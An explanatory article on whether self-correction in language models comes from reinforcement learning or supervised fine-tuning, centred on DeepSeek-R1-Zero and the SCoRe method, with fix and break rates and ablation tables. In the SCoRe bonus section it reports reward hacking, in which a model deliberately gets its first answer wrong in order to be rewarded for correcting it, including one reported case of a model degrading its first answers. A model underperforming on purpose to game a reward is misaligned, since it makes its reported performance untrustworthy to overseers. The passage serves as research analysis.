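# Self-reflection in language models: does it come from reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and why?

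## What self-reflection means and how the two training methods work

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When given a mathematics problem, many current models write out long working, called the reasoning trace, before stating an answer. Self-reflection is a model's re-examination of its own earlier reasoning or answer, whether or not the answer changes. Developers shape this behaviour mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains a model to give high probability to the tokens of example responses. In RL, the model writes its own responses, which are scored with a reward, and training makes each response more or less likely according to its score. Many researchers think that RL produces reflection that works, while SFT produces text that only reads like reflection. How well that view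 holds up depends partly on how reflection is defined.

### Three meanings of the word

Take an invented trace for the product 17 × 24:

> 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 58 = 398. Wait, let me recheck that. 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408.

The words "Wait, let me recheck that" are a reflection marker. Markers are easy to count with a simple text search, but they are weak evidence of self-reflection. After this one, the trace could have continued "17 × 4 is 58, so 398 stands" and left the error uncorrected.

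The answer in the trace also changes, from 398 to 408. Changing the answer is a second sense of reflection, but a change has no value in itself, because a model that began with 408 could write the same marker, make a mistake in the recheck and finish on 398.

In the third sense, the one users want, self-reflection means changing an answer when it is wrong, and only then. A single trace can't establish this, because a model that revised every answer might also turn 398 into 408 here, but it would ruin correct answers elsewhere. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this third sense functional verification and separates it from the fluent production of phrases like "Let me recheck". The older term intrinsic self-correction covers replacing one's own wrong answer with a right one when no outside signal has marked it as wrong, but it doesn't cover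 leaving right answers alone.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for the base model behind its R1 systems, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Some developers then add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a narrower collection rich in mathematics, code or worked reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier report from the same company, the developers trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters on a further 500 billion tokens, drawing on a collection of 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They then applied SFT, followed by RL on about 144,000 questions. The RL stage raised accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

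This order is only a convention. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, a recipe now known as zero-RL. It trained DeepSeek-R1 with SFT on a few thousand worked examples, then RL, then more SFT, then more RL. Comparisons between "an RL model" and "an SFT model" are therefore often between two models that were each trained with both methods.

### What each method optimises

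SFT minimises a loss that adds up token log-probabilities. For a problem $x$ and an example response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability the model gives to token $y_t$ after the problem and all earlier tokens. (Some versions divide by the length of the response.) A token that already has probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The pressure is greatest on tokens the model would hardly ever have written itself.

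RL follows the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the expected reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(y) \sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The sum contains the same log-probabilities as before, but the response $y$ now comes from the model itself, and a number $A(y)$, the advantage, multiplies the whole sum. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* treats SFT as the case where this coefficient always equals 1.

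There are several ways to compute an advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for R1, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used groups of 16 responses. Suppose 4 responses in a group are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. Each right response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the rewards.

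Most RL recipes also include a KL penalty, a term that discourages drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before RL. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the model's own responses, of the summed log-ratios between the new and the old token probabilities. A large $\beta$ holds the model near its old habits, including its habits of rechecking or not rechecking. Practice varies widely. DeepSeek used 0.04 for its mathematics model and 0.001 for R1-Zero, and in the second case it also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. *LaViDa-R1* (2026), on multimodal models, works through GRPO with $\beta$ at zero.

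The two formulas are close enough that some researchers treat SFT as a kind of RL. *S-GRPO* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, the GRPO objective reduces to the SFT loss if you set the group size to 1, replace the sampled response with the example response, fix the reward at 1 and drop the KL penalty. The algebra is sound, but the methods still differ because SFT trains on text the model did not write, and only RL can give a response a negative coefficient.

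### What a wrong answer can teach

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by adding 340 and 58, writes 398 and stops. Ordinary SFT does not use this response because it is not among the training examples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a variant of SFT, lets the model generate responses but trains only on the correct ones, so this response gets a coefficient of zero. If another response in the group was right, GRPO gives this one a negative advantage and lowers the probability of every token in it, including the correct 340 as well as the mistaken 58.

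A trace can contain both a mistake and its correction, as the invented trace above does. If that trace serves as an SFT example, the model learns to write both the mistaken 58 and the recheck, because the loss covers every token. RL that rewards only the final answer has the same problem. The trace ends on the correct answer, 408, so its advantage is positive, and that advantage multiplies the gradient at both "58" and "Wait". Rewards for individual steps could treat the mistake and the recheck differently, but DeepSeek did not use them for R1-Zero.

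RL also compares the responses in the group. Responses that recheck and still finish on 398 become less likely, and so do responses that reach 408 and then abandon it. Over many problems, rechecking should become more likely in situations where it tends to end in a right answer. Because RL trains on on-policy data, meaning responses the model generates at that point in training, the mistakes are the model's own, whereas any mistakes in an SFT example are those of whoever wrote it.

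### Two settings for studying reflection

In the first setting, the model answers, receives an instruction to revise, and answers again. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, told their models that "There might be an error in the solution above" and asked for a corrected version. The models got this text whether or not the first answer was right, so it carries no information about correctness, though its wording hints that there is an error. Because the two answers are clearly separated, this setting suits direct comparisons of SFT with multi-turn RL, which rewards a model over a sequence of attempts.

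In the second setting, the model re-examines its work without interruption inside one reasoning trace, and researchers have to find the answers afterwards. Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) had another language model mark every line of each trace that contained a candidate answer. They count the text between two successive candidates as a reflection. Human readers checked 426 of the answer extractions and accepted 94%.

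Kang and colleagues' definition excludes corrections made before the model first states an answer, so they would have found no reflection in the invented trace if it had corrected 58 to 68 before giving any total. The procedure in *The First Impression Problem* (2025) instead looks for the earliest passage that contains the model's final answer, so it would skip 398 and report 408 as the point where the model first reached its answer.

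### Fix rates, break rates and their denominators

First-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the first complete answer is right. The fix rate, p(F→T), is the probability that a right answer follows a wrong one, and the break rate, p(T→F), is the probability that a wrong answer follows a right one.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 5 | 1 | 6 |
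| Wrong at first | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The model fixed one of its four wrong answers, a fix rate of 25%, and changed one of its six right answers to a wrong one, a break rate of about 17%. Each change affects 10% of the ten problems, so accuracy stays at 60%, just as it would if the model had changed nothing.

With first-answer accuracy $a$, the accuracy after revision is

$$a + (1-a)\,p(F \to T) - a\,p(T \to F),$$

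so revision pays only if the fix rate exceeds the break rate by a factor of more than $a/(1-a)$. At 60% accuracy that factor is 1.5, exactly where the ten-problem model sits. At 95% it is 19. A strong model has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose.

Papers often report fixes and breaks as shares of all problems, which can look very different from the fix and break rates. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the untrained starting model got 52.6% of MATH problems right at first. On revision it fixed 4.6% of all problems and broke 15.8%, finishing at 41.4%. It therefore fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and broke 30% of its right ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned 3% of all problems from wrong to right on a set of logic puzzles. It had solved 97% at the first attempt,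 so its fix rate was 100%.

Kang and colleagues use a third denominator. They find that corrective reflections mostly make up less than 2% of all reflections, including the many that follow an answer that was already right, so this figure is not a fix rate.

### Where the question came from

The doubt about self-correction dates from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice common-sense questions, where the wrong options are often plausible enough that a model asked to reconsider may switch to one.

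Earlier papers had found gains from the same kind of prompting. Huang and colleagues traced several of these gains to oracle labels. The experimenters had used the known correct answer to stop the process once the model was right, which forced the break rate to zero. The prompting raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3% with the labels, but lowered it to 75.1% without them. Huang and colleagues concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning", which means they failed at reflection in the third sense even though they had no trouble with the first.

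That result applies to models from 2023. When Stav and colleagues repeated the test on five newer models, revised answers scored higher than first answers on every benchmark when they pooled the models' results. The gains were largest on the logic puzzles, where a model can check a proposed solution line by line. Mistral Large's score on these rose from 35% to 65%. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, two of the five models still scored slightly lower after revising. The study did not vary how the models were trained, so it cannot show what caused the improvement.

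In 2024 Kumar and colleagues used RL to train self-correction deliberately. By contrast, DeepSeek rewarded only correct final answers and a prescribed format when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. The developers highlighted an "aha moment" from the middle of training, when the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" partway through an equation and started the derivation again. They originally described this, in wording that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces, as a phase in which the model learned to give a problem more thinking time by re-evaluating its approach. In the Nature version, published that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes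 reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) characterised the moment by a sudden increase in the word "wait". They concluded that reflection "seemed to emerge organically during the RL process". One researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that the model had been "quite influential", and the idea that RL gives rise to reflection spread with it.

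The evidence for that idea is mostly counts of marker words, which don't measure a fix rate or a break rate. Three people drew up a list of ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. Some of that rise may only reflect longer responses, which contain more of most words. The count also depends on which words are on the list, and *The First Impression Problem* uses only "Wait" and "But" for English. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to that change.

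*DeepSeek-R1* also gives a reason to doubt that RL started from nothing. The base model's pretraining data included a significant volume of reasoning traces, and some of its web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Other researchers have since found reflection in base models that had undergone neither SFT nor RL. DeepSeek objected to SFT because of what the examples contain. Human-written solutions tend to leave out explicit reflection and verification, so a model that imitates them doesn't learn to do either. DeepSeek then used reasoning traces discovered through RL as SFT examples for six smaller models.

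## Supervised fine-tuning against multi-turn reinforcement learning in two-attempt experiments

The idea that RL teaches self-correction where SFT fails comes mainly from experiments that Kumar and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind and first published in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1-Zero. They tried to teach revision with SFT, worked out why it failed, and designed an RL method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), to avoid the same failures. The models they trained are long out of date, but later papers still use SCoRe as a baseline.

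### How the experiments worked

For mathematics, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH benchmark. They moved 4,500 of its test problems into the training set and kept the other 500 for evaluation. For code, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and evaluated it on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. In both cases the model made two attempts, with the fixed instruction to revise between them. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference or the program passed every test, and 0 otherwise.

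In one example of a successful revision by a model trained with SCoRe, the task was to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. In its first attempt, the model correctly calculated 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. In its second, it replaced the 8 with a 1 before multiplying, got 24, and gave the correct remainder of 3. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the model was especially good at correcting calculations, often by writing out more steps.

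### Teaching revision with SFT

Both SFT baselines used two-attempt responses that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote before any of this training. STaR, adapted from a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, fine-tunes only on responses in which a wrong first attempt was followed by a right second one. This filter discards most of the data, because the untrained model fixed so few of its wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues ran three rounds of STaR.

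Pair-SFT, adapted from a 2023 paper by Welleck and colleagues, avoids that waste by joining a wrong response to a right one, as if the model had written the right one to revise the wrong one. The right response may not address the particular mistake in the wrong one. Kumar and colleagues ran one round of Pair-SFT.

Every example in both datasets starts wrong and ends right, so neither includes an example of a model keeping a right answer. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested versions with added correct-to-correct pairs, in which both attempts are right. The table gives the results on the 500 MATH problems, with fixes and breaks as shares of all problems.

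| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct-to-correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with correct-to-correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

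STaR on its own made revision worse. After training, the model changed 98 right answers to wrong ones, up from 79 before, as one might expect when the answer changes in every training example. Adding pairs in which both attempts are correct cut that number to 11, but it also cut the number of wrong answers the model fixed from 27 to 13. With the same kind of pairs added to Pair-SFT, the model fixed no wrong answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

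The proportion of correct-to-correct pairs seems to affect how much a model changes its answers, from too much to not at all. Kumar and colleagues report only two proportions for each method, so a better mixture may exist. Even so, none of the four SFT models gained more than 1.8 points, or nine problems, from its second attempt.

### Distribution shift

Kumar and colleagues attribute the weak results to two problems. One is distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model trains on and the inputs it later receives. Pair-SFT trains a model to correct mistakes it made before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the mistakes the model makes, so the training examples no longer match them.

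To test this, they measured how often a Pair-SFT model turned wrong first attempts into right second ones over the course of training. They used both a fixed set of first attempts from the initial model and first attempts that the model wrote itself at each point in training. Correction of the fixed attempts improved throughout, on both training and held-out validation problems, but correction of the model's own attempts got substantially worse.

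The decline is unlikely to come from the model having fewer mistakes to fix, because first-attempt accuracy was almost the same after Pair-SFT (52.4%) as before (52.6%). But the damage was limited, since the Pair-SFT model still fixed 27 problems in the final evaluation, four more than the untrained model.

The code experiments point the same way. MBPP-R is a repair benchmark made of incorrect programs that PaLM 2, an older Google model, wrote for MBPP problems. Pair-SFT raised the repair score from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. When the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the untrained model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. So Pair-SFT taught the model to repair another model's code but made it worse at revising its own. The different benchmarks weaken this evidence, because the model had trained on MBPP but not on HumanEval.

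### Behaviour collapse

The other problem is behaviour collapse, in which a model learns to write the best first attempt it can and then barely changes it. Kumar and colleagues measured this with an edit distance ratio, which is the number of edits needed to turn the first attempt into the second, divided by the combined length of the two. A ratio of zero means that the model repeated its first attempt exactly.

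The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer. After SFT the ratios bunched up near zero, and the models often made no edits at all. Pair-SFT with correct-to-correct pairs is the extreme case. SFT rewards a model for giving high probability to the second attempt in each example, and when much of that text repeats the first attempt, copying is an easy way to get there. (Zhao and colleagues later offered an explanation based on gradients.)

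STaR's edit ratios looked similar on training and validation problems, while Pair-SFT's differed somewhat, so distribution shift seems to have hurt Pair-SFT more. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training with on-policy data can fix distribution shift but not collapse.

### Plain multi-turn RL collapses too

RL trains on mistakes sampled from the current model, so it should not suffer from distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues first tried the simplest version, in which the model made two attempts at each problem and was rewarded only for the second. Both attempts improved together, and the gap between them stayed the same, although one would expect this reward to widen it. The share of problems on which the model changed its answer fell quickly.

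Part of the reason is that the same parameters produce both attempts, so what the model learns for the second attempt also helps with the first. But Kumar and colleagues give a more basic reason, which is that two quite different strategies do equally well on the training set. In the 17 × 24 example, a model that answers 398 and then corrects itself to 408 earns a reward of 1 for its second attempt, and so does a model that answers 408 both times. If training rewards both attempts, the model that repeats its answer earns a total of 2, while the one that corrects itself earns 1.

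Training repeats the same problems many times, so a model can earn a high reward by learning to answer them correctly on the first attempt and then repeating its answer. The training reward does not distinguish this strategy from learning to correct mistakes. The difference appears only on new problems, where some first attempts will be wrong and a model that has learned to repeat itself will not correct them. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known difficulty in meta-learning (training a system to learn new tasks from a few examples), where a system can ignore the examples and memorise the answers to its training tasks.

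### Stage I: hold the first attempt still

SCoRe tries to make correction the more rewarding strategy, and it does so in two stages. Write $x_1$ for the problem, and $x_2$ for the problem together with the first attempt and the instruction to revise. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for the two attempts. Stage I maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_2 - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_1)\big)\right].$$

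As in the plain version, only the second attempt earns a reward. This version adds a strong KL penalty on the first attempt, which keeps it close to what the untrained model would have written. The model therefore keeps making roughly the same first-attempt mistakes and can earn more reward only by writing better second attempts. For MATH, the penalty's weight $\beta_2$ was 0.1, ten times the ordinary KL weight of 0.01 that applied throughout training.

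Stage I is meant to give the next stage a starting point where the two attempts differ. It deliberately limits improvement on the first attempt, so it isn't expected to produce a good final model. During Stage I, the model continued to change its answer on the second attempt much more often than under plain multi-turn RL.

### Stage II: train both attempts and add a bonus

Stage II lifts the strong penalty and trains both attempts together:

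$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(r_i - \beta_1\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)\Big)\right].$$

On its own this objective could collapse again, for the reason given above. Kumar and colleagues therefore add a progress bonus to the reward for the second attempt,

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

with $\alpha = 10$. There are four possible cases.

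| First attempt | Second attempt | Bonus | Total reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −10 | −10 |

The bonus encourages the model to keep right answers as strongly as it encourages it to fix wrong ones. After a wrong first attempt, a right second attempt gets 11 more reward than a wrong one. The difference is also 11 after a right first attempt, where a right second attempt gets 1 and a wrong one gets −10.

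With the bonus, the total reward for the second attempt is $r_2 + 10(r_2 - r_1) = 11r_2 - 10r_1$. Since $r_1$ is fixed before the second attempt starts, the $-10r_1$ term contributes zero on average to the policy gradient for that attempt. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as raising the reward for a correct second attempt from 1 to 11 while leaving the first attempt's reward and the KL penalty unchanged.

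This holds only because SCoRe applies the bonus to the tokens of the second attempt and gives the first attempt only its own reward. If the bonus applied to the whole sequence, the total would be $11r_2 - 9r_1$. A model that got its first attempt wrong on purpose and then corrected it would earn 11, compared with 2 for a model that was right both times. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, warn that rewarding only the difference between attempts encourages this kind of cheating. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing a model degrade its first answers during their work on a related method.

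Kumar and colleagues tried passing part of the second attempt's reward back to the first attempt, using a discount factor of 0.8 and a smaller bonus ($\alpha = 1$). The model collapsed into making no corrections, as it had under plain multi-turn RL.

### Results and ablations

On MATH, SCoRe reached 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second, a gain of 4.4 points. Pair-SFT gained 1.8 points and the untrained model lost 11.2. Self-Refine, a prompting method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, lost 1.0. On HumanEval, SCoRe went from 52.4% to 64.6%, a gain of 12.2 points, while the untrained model gained 3.0 and Pair-SFT lost 1.8.

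SCoRe did not change any correct answers to wrong ones at the two easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, and it fixed similar shares of problems at the other three. Given up to ten attempts, it improved slightly after the second and then levelled off. Pair-SFT did not improve after its second attempt, and the untrained model never got back above its first-attempt performance.

Revision should also be compared with a simpler method, which is to sample many answers and take the most common one. With 32 solutions per problem, sampling them all independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 first attempts and 16 revisions of them raised it by 10.5 points.

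To find out which parts of SCoRe mattered, Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on MATH.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Single-turn RL only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of RL in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
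| No first attempts sampled from the current model | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

Single-turn RL, which rewards one attempt and never shows the model a revision, produced the best first attempts, but the model's score fell 2.4 points when it revised them. RL alone therefore did not produce useful self-correction in this setting. It did remove most of the harm from revising, since the untrained model's score had fallen 11.2 points. Kumar and colleagues don't break that result down into wrong answers corrected and right answers made wrong, so it is hard to say why the drop was smaller.

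Stage I and the bonus each account for about two points, and the model still gained from its second attempt when either was missing. Among the multi-turn versions, the model in the last row of the table had the biggest drop. It was still trained with RL, but no longer on first attempts from the current model, and its gain from revising almost disappeared. This fits the distribution-shift diagnosis better than any of the SFT results do, because the training method stayed the same and only the source of the mistakes changed.

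Replacing RL with STaR in Stage II is the closest these experiments come to a controlled test of SFT against RL. Both versions start from the same Stage I checkpoint, which was itself trained with RL, so the STaR version isn't purely SFT. Its second-attempt accuracy was six points lower than the RL version's. But it gained 2.2 points between attempts, the same as RL without Stage I and almost the same as RL without the bonus. So in this test RL's clearest advantage is in overall accuracy, and its advantage in revision depends on using all the parts of SCoRe.

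### Fewer broken answers, or more fixed ones?

Of the 500 MATH test problems, SCoRe fixed 29 (5.8%), Pair-SFT fixed 27 (5.4%), and the untrained model fixed 23. These results support a narrower description of SCoRe than the one Kumar and colleagues give, which is that it teaches a model to correct its mistakes.

SCoRe improved self-correction mostly by making the model less likely to change right answers to wrong ones. On its second attempt, the SCoRe model did this on 7 problems (1.4% of the total), compared with 79 for the untrained model. SCoRe's accuracy rose between attempts while the untrained model's fell, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. Of that difference, 14.4 points come from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones.

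Comparing results as shares of all problems puts SCoRe at a slight disadvantage, because its better first attempts left fewer errors to fix, and those were probably the harder ones. The fix and break rates account for this.

| MATH | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Pair-SFT | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 14.5% | 2.3% |

SCoRe still has the highest fix rate, but with around 200 wrong first attempts per model, its lead of about three points over Pair-SFT is no larger than the standard error of the difference. The evidence for a difference in break rates is stronger, though Pair-SFT had already removed 61 of the untrained model's 79 breaks using only supervised examples.

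SCoRe's final accuracy was 10.2 points higher than Pair-SFT's, but 7.6 points of that lead were already there at the first attempt, before any revision. Single-turn RL scored 61.8% on its first attempts. SCoRe's two stages, bonus and second attempt together therefore added 2.6 points, or 13 problems, over ordinary RL with one attempt.

Kumar and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. A rough calculation from the number of answers fixed and broken on the second attempt suggests that SCoRe's 4.4-point gain is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test problems. SCoRe's gain exceeds Pair-SFT's by 2.6 points, but this difference is less certain because its standard error is nearly two points. The two-point differences in the ablations amount to about ten problems each. These estimates do not account for variation between training runs of the same model.

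The code results support the stronger claim better. On HumanEval, SCoRe fixed 25 programs and broke 5, while the untrained model fixed 13 and broke 8. SCoRe's first attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's, so better first answers can't explain the gain. The model seems to have learned to repair its mistakes, although HumanEval has only 164 problems.

Kumar and colleagues used only Google models: two Gemini models and the open 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They trained Gemma 2 with three attempts instead of two, and split Stage I into two parts to accommodate the extra attempt. After Stage I, Gemma 2 scored 16.6% on MATH at the first attempt, 18.4% at the second and 23.2% at the third. After Stage II, it scored 23.0%, 24.0% and 24.0%. Stage II raised the first-attempt score almost to the earlier third-attempt score, and revision then added only one point. A user would be happy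 with this result, but it is close to what the bonus was supposed to prevent.

### What happened when others trained SCoRe

DeepMind did not release its code, so later groups had to rebuild the method from its description. Cho and colleagues tried it on coding tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but training failed in Stage I. The KL term for the first attempt exploded and the reward fell to zero.

They think this happens because the small model hardly revises to begin with. In 93% of the cases where its second attempt was wrong, that attempt was nearly identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the two attempts are almost the same text, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing. The collapse went away when they first used SFT to teach the model to write a second attempt that differed from its first. SCoRe seems to need a model that already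 makes real revisions, and here SFT produced one.

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, had more success with instruction-tuned models, which had already been through SFT. They compared SCoRe with single-turn RL and plain multi-turn RL on the same 500 MATH problems, and they averaged over 32 samples per problem, which removes much of the noise in the original test. (Their own method has the model judge its first attempt before deciding whether to revise.)

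| First → second attempt | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 53.2 → 52.4% | 28.7 → 26.6% | 76.0 → 76.1% |
| Single-turn RL | 61.6 → 62.4% | 32.4 → 32.4% | 79.5 → 80.2% |
| Plain multi-turn RL | 62.1 → 64.0% | 33.3 → 35.4% | 80.0 → 81.2% |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9% | 32.0 → 35.2% | 79.5 → 81.5% |

Jiang and colleagues saw the collapse that Kumar and colleagues described. Under plain multi-turn RL, the share of answers that changed between attempts dropped sharply, and SCoRe slowed the drop. But the collapse hardly lowered final scores, since plain multi-turn RL finished within 0.3 points of SCoRe on all three models. Changing fewer answers may even be sensible for a model whose first answers are getting better. On the larger Qwen model, however, SCoRe had a higher average over four benchmarks, at 37.4% against 36.9% for plain multi-turn RL.

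The starting points differ too. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points when asked to revise, while these three models lost about two at most. Most of SCoRe's original advantage on MATH came from stopping the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, so SCoRe has much less to gain with a model that rarely does this. Single-turn RL lost 2.4 points on revision in the original experiments but none here. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong current model may already correct itself while reasoning towards its first answer, which would leave even less for a second attempt to add.

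Jiang and colleagues also asked the trained models to judge whether their own answers were right. The 7-billion-parameter model recognised 57.8% of its right answers as right before training and 74.6% after SCoRe. The share of its wrong answers that it recognised as wrong rose only from 14.3% to 15.2%. The original MATH results show the same pattern, with the model becoming better at keeping right answers but hardly any better at spotting wrong ones. However, SCoRe never trains a model to give explicit verdicts, so this test may miss some of what the model learned.

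A harder test is whether the model keeps its correct answers when given an argument against them. Abbasloo and Cheng, at Microsoft Research, used SCoRe to train Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, three times each. In their evaluation, the model answers a question, reads a case against its answer, written by itself or by another model, and then gives a final answer. They separate two reasons why the final answers might improve: better first answers, and better decisions about when to keep an answer and when to change it.

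Averaged over nine benchmarks, SCoRe raised first-answer accuracy from 53.3% to 55.3% on one model and from 27.0% to 32.9% on the other, but the decisions did not improve. On a separate set of 327 questions, the decisions contributed −1.3 points to final accuracy for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, and the confidence interval for Gemma included zero. When Qwen argued against itself, it abandoned a right answer on 12.2% of items after SCoRe training, compared with 10.3% before.

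This differs from SCoRe's training task, in which the model gets a fixed instruction and no counterargument. The training was also much shorter, at 250 steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, compared with 3,000 in the original MATH experiment. Like Jiang and colleagues, Abbasloo and Cheng compared SCoRe only with prompting and other kinds of RL, so neither study repeats the original comparison with SFT.

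## Which ingredient of training produces self-correction

Unlike SFT, RL in Kumar and colleagues' experiments trained the model on its own current mistakes, made failed responses less likely, rewarded both attempts and drew far more samples. Any of these differences could explain why RL led to better revisions, and some of them are possible without RL. Later studies vary fewer of them at a time, mostly on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

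### Four ways to train a small code model

Cho and colleagues, who saw SCoRe collapse on a small model, also compared several other methods on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Every method used the same 374 MBPP problems for training.

- Turn-SFT fine-tunes on equal amounts of one-attempt examples, which are right, and two-attempt examples, in which a right program follows a wrong one.
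- Self-Corrector uses two copies of a model. One writes the first attempt and stays frozen, while the other learns to revise it through SFT on wrong-to-right pairs.
- Turn-RL takes first attempts from a stored set and applies RL only to the second.
- CoCoS, the group's own method, samples both attempts from the current model and applies RL to both.

These results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 MBPP test problems. The fix and break rates are calculated from the published shares of all problems.

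| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-SFT | 44.2% | 44.4% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Self-Corrector | 43.8% | 48.8% | 19.9% | 14.2% |
| Turn-RL | 46.4% | 48.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| CoCoS | 45.0% | 54.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% |

Self-Corrector repaired a fifth of the wrong programs, the same share as CoCoS, so SFT can teach a model to fix its mistakes. It was bad at leaving correct programs alone, which is unsurprising since every training example begins with a wrong one. Because the first model is frozen, the mistakes the corrector has to fix stay the same during training. They can shift in Turn-SFT, which hardly changed the outcome of any problem.

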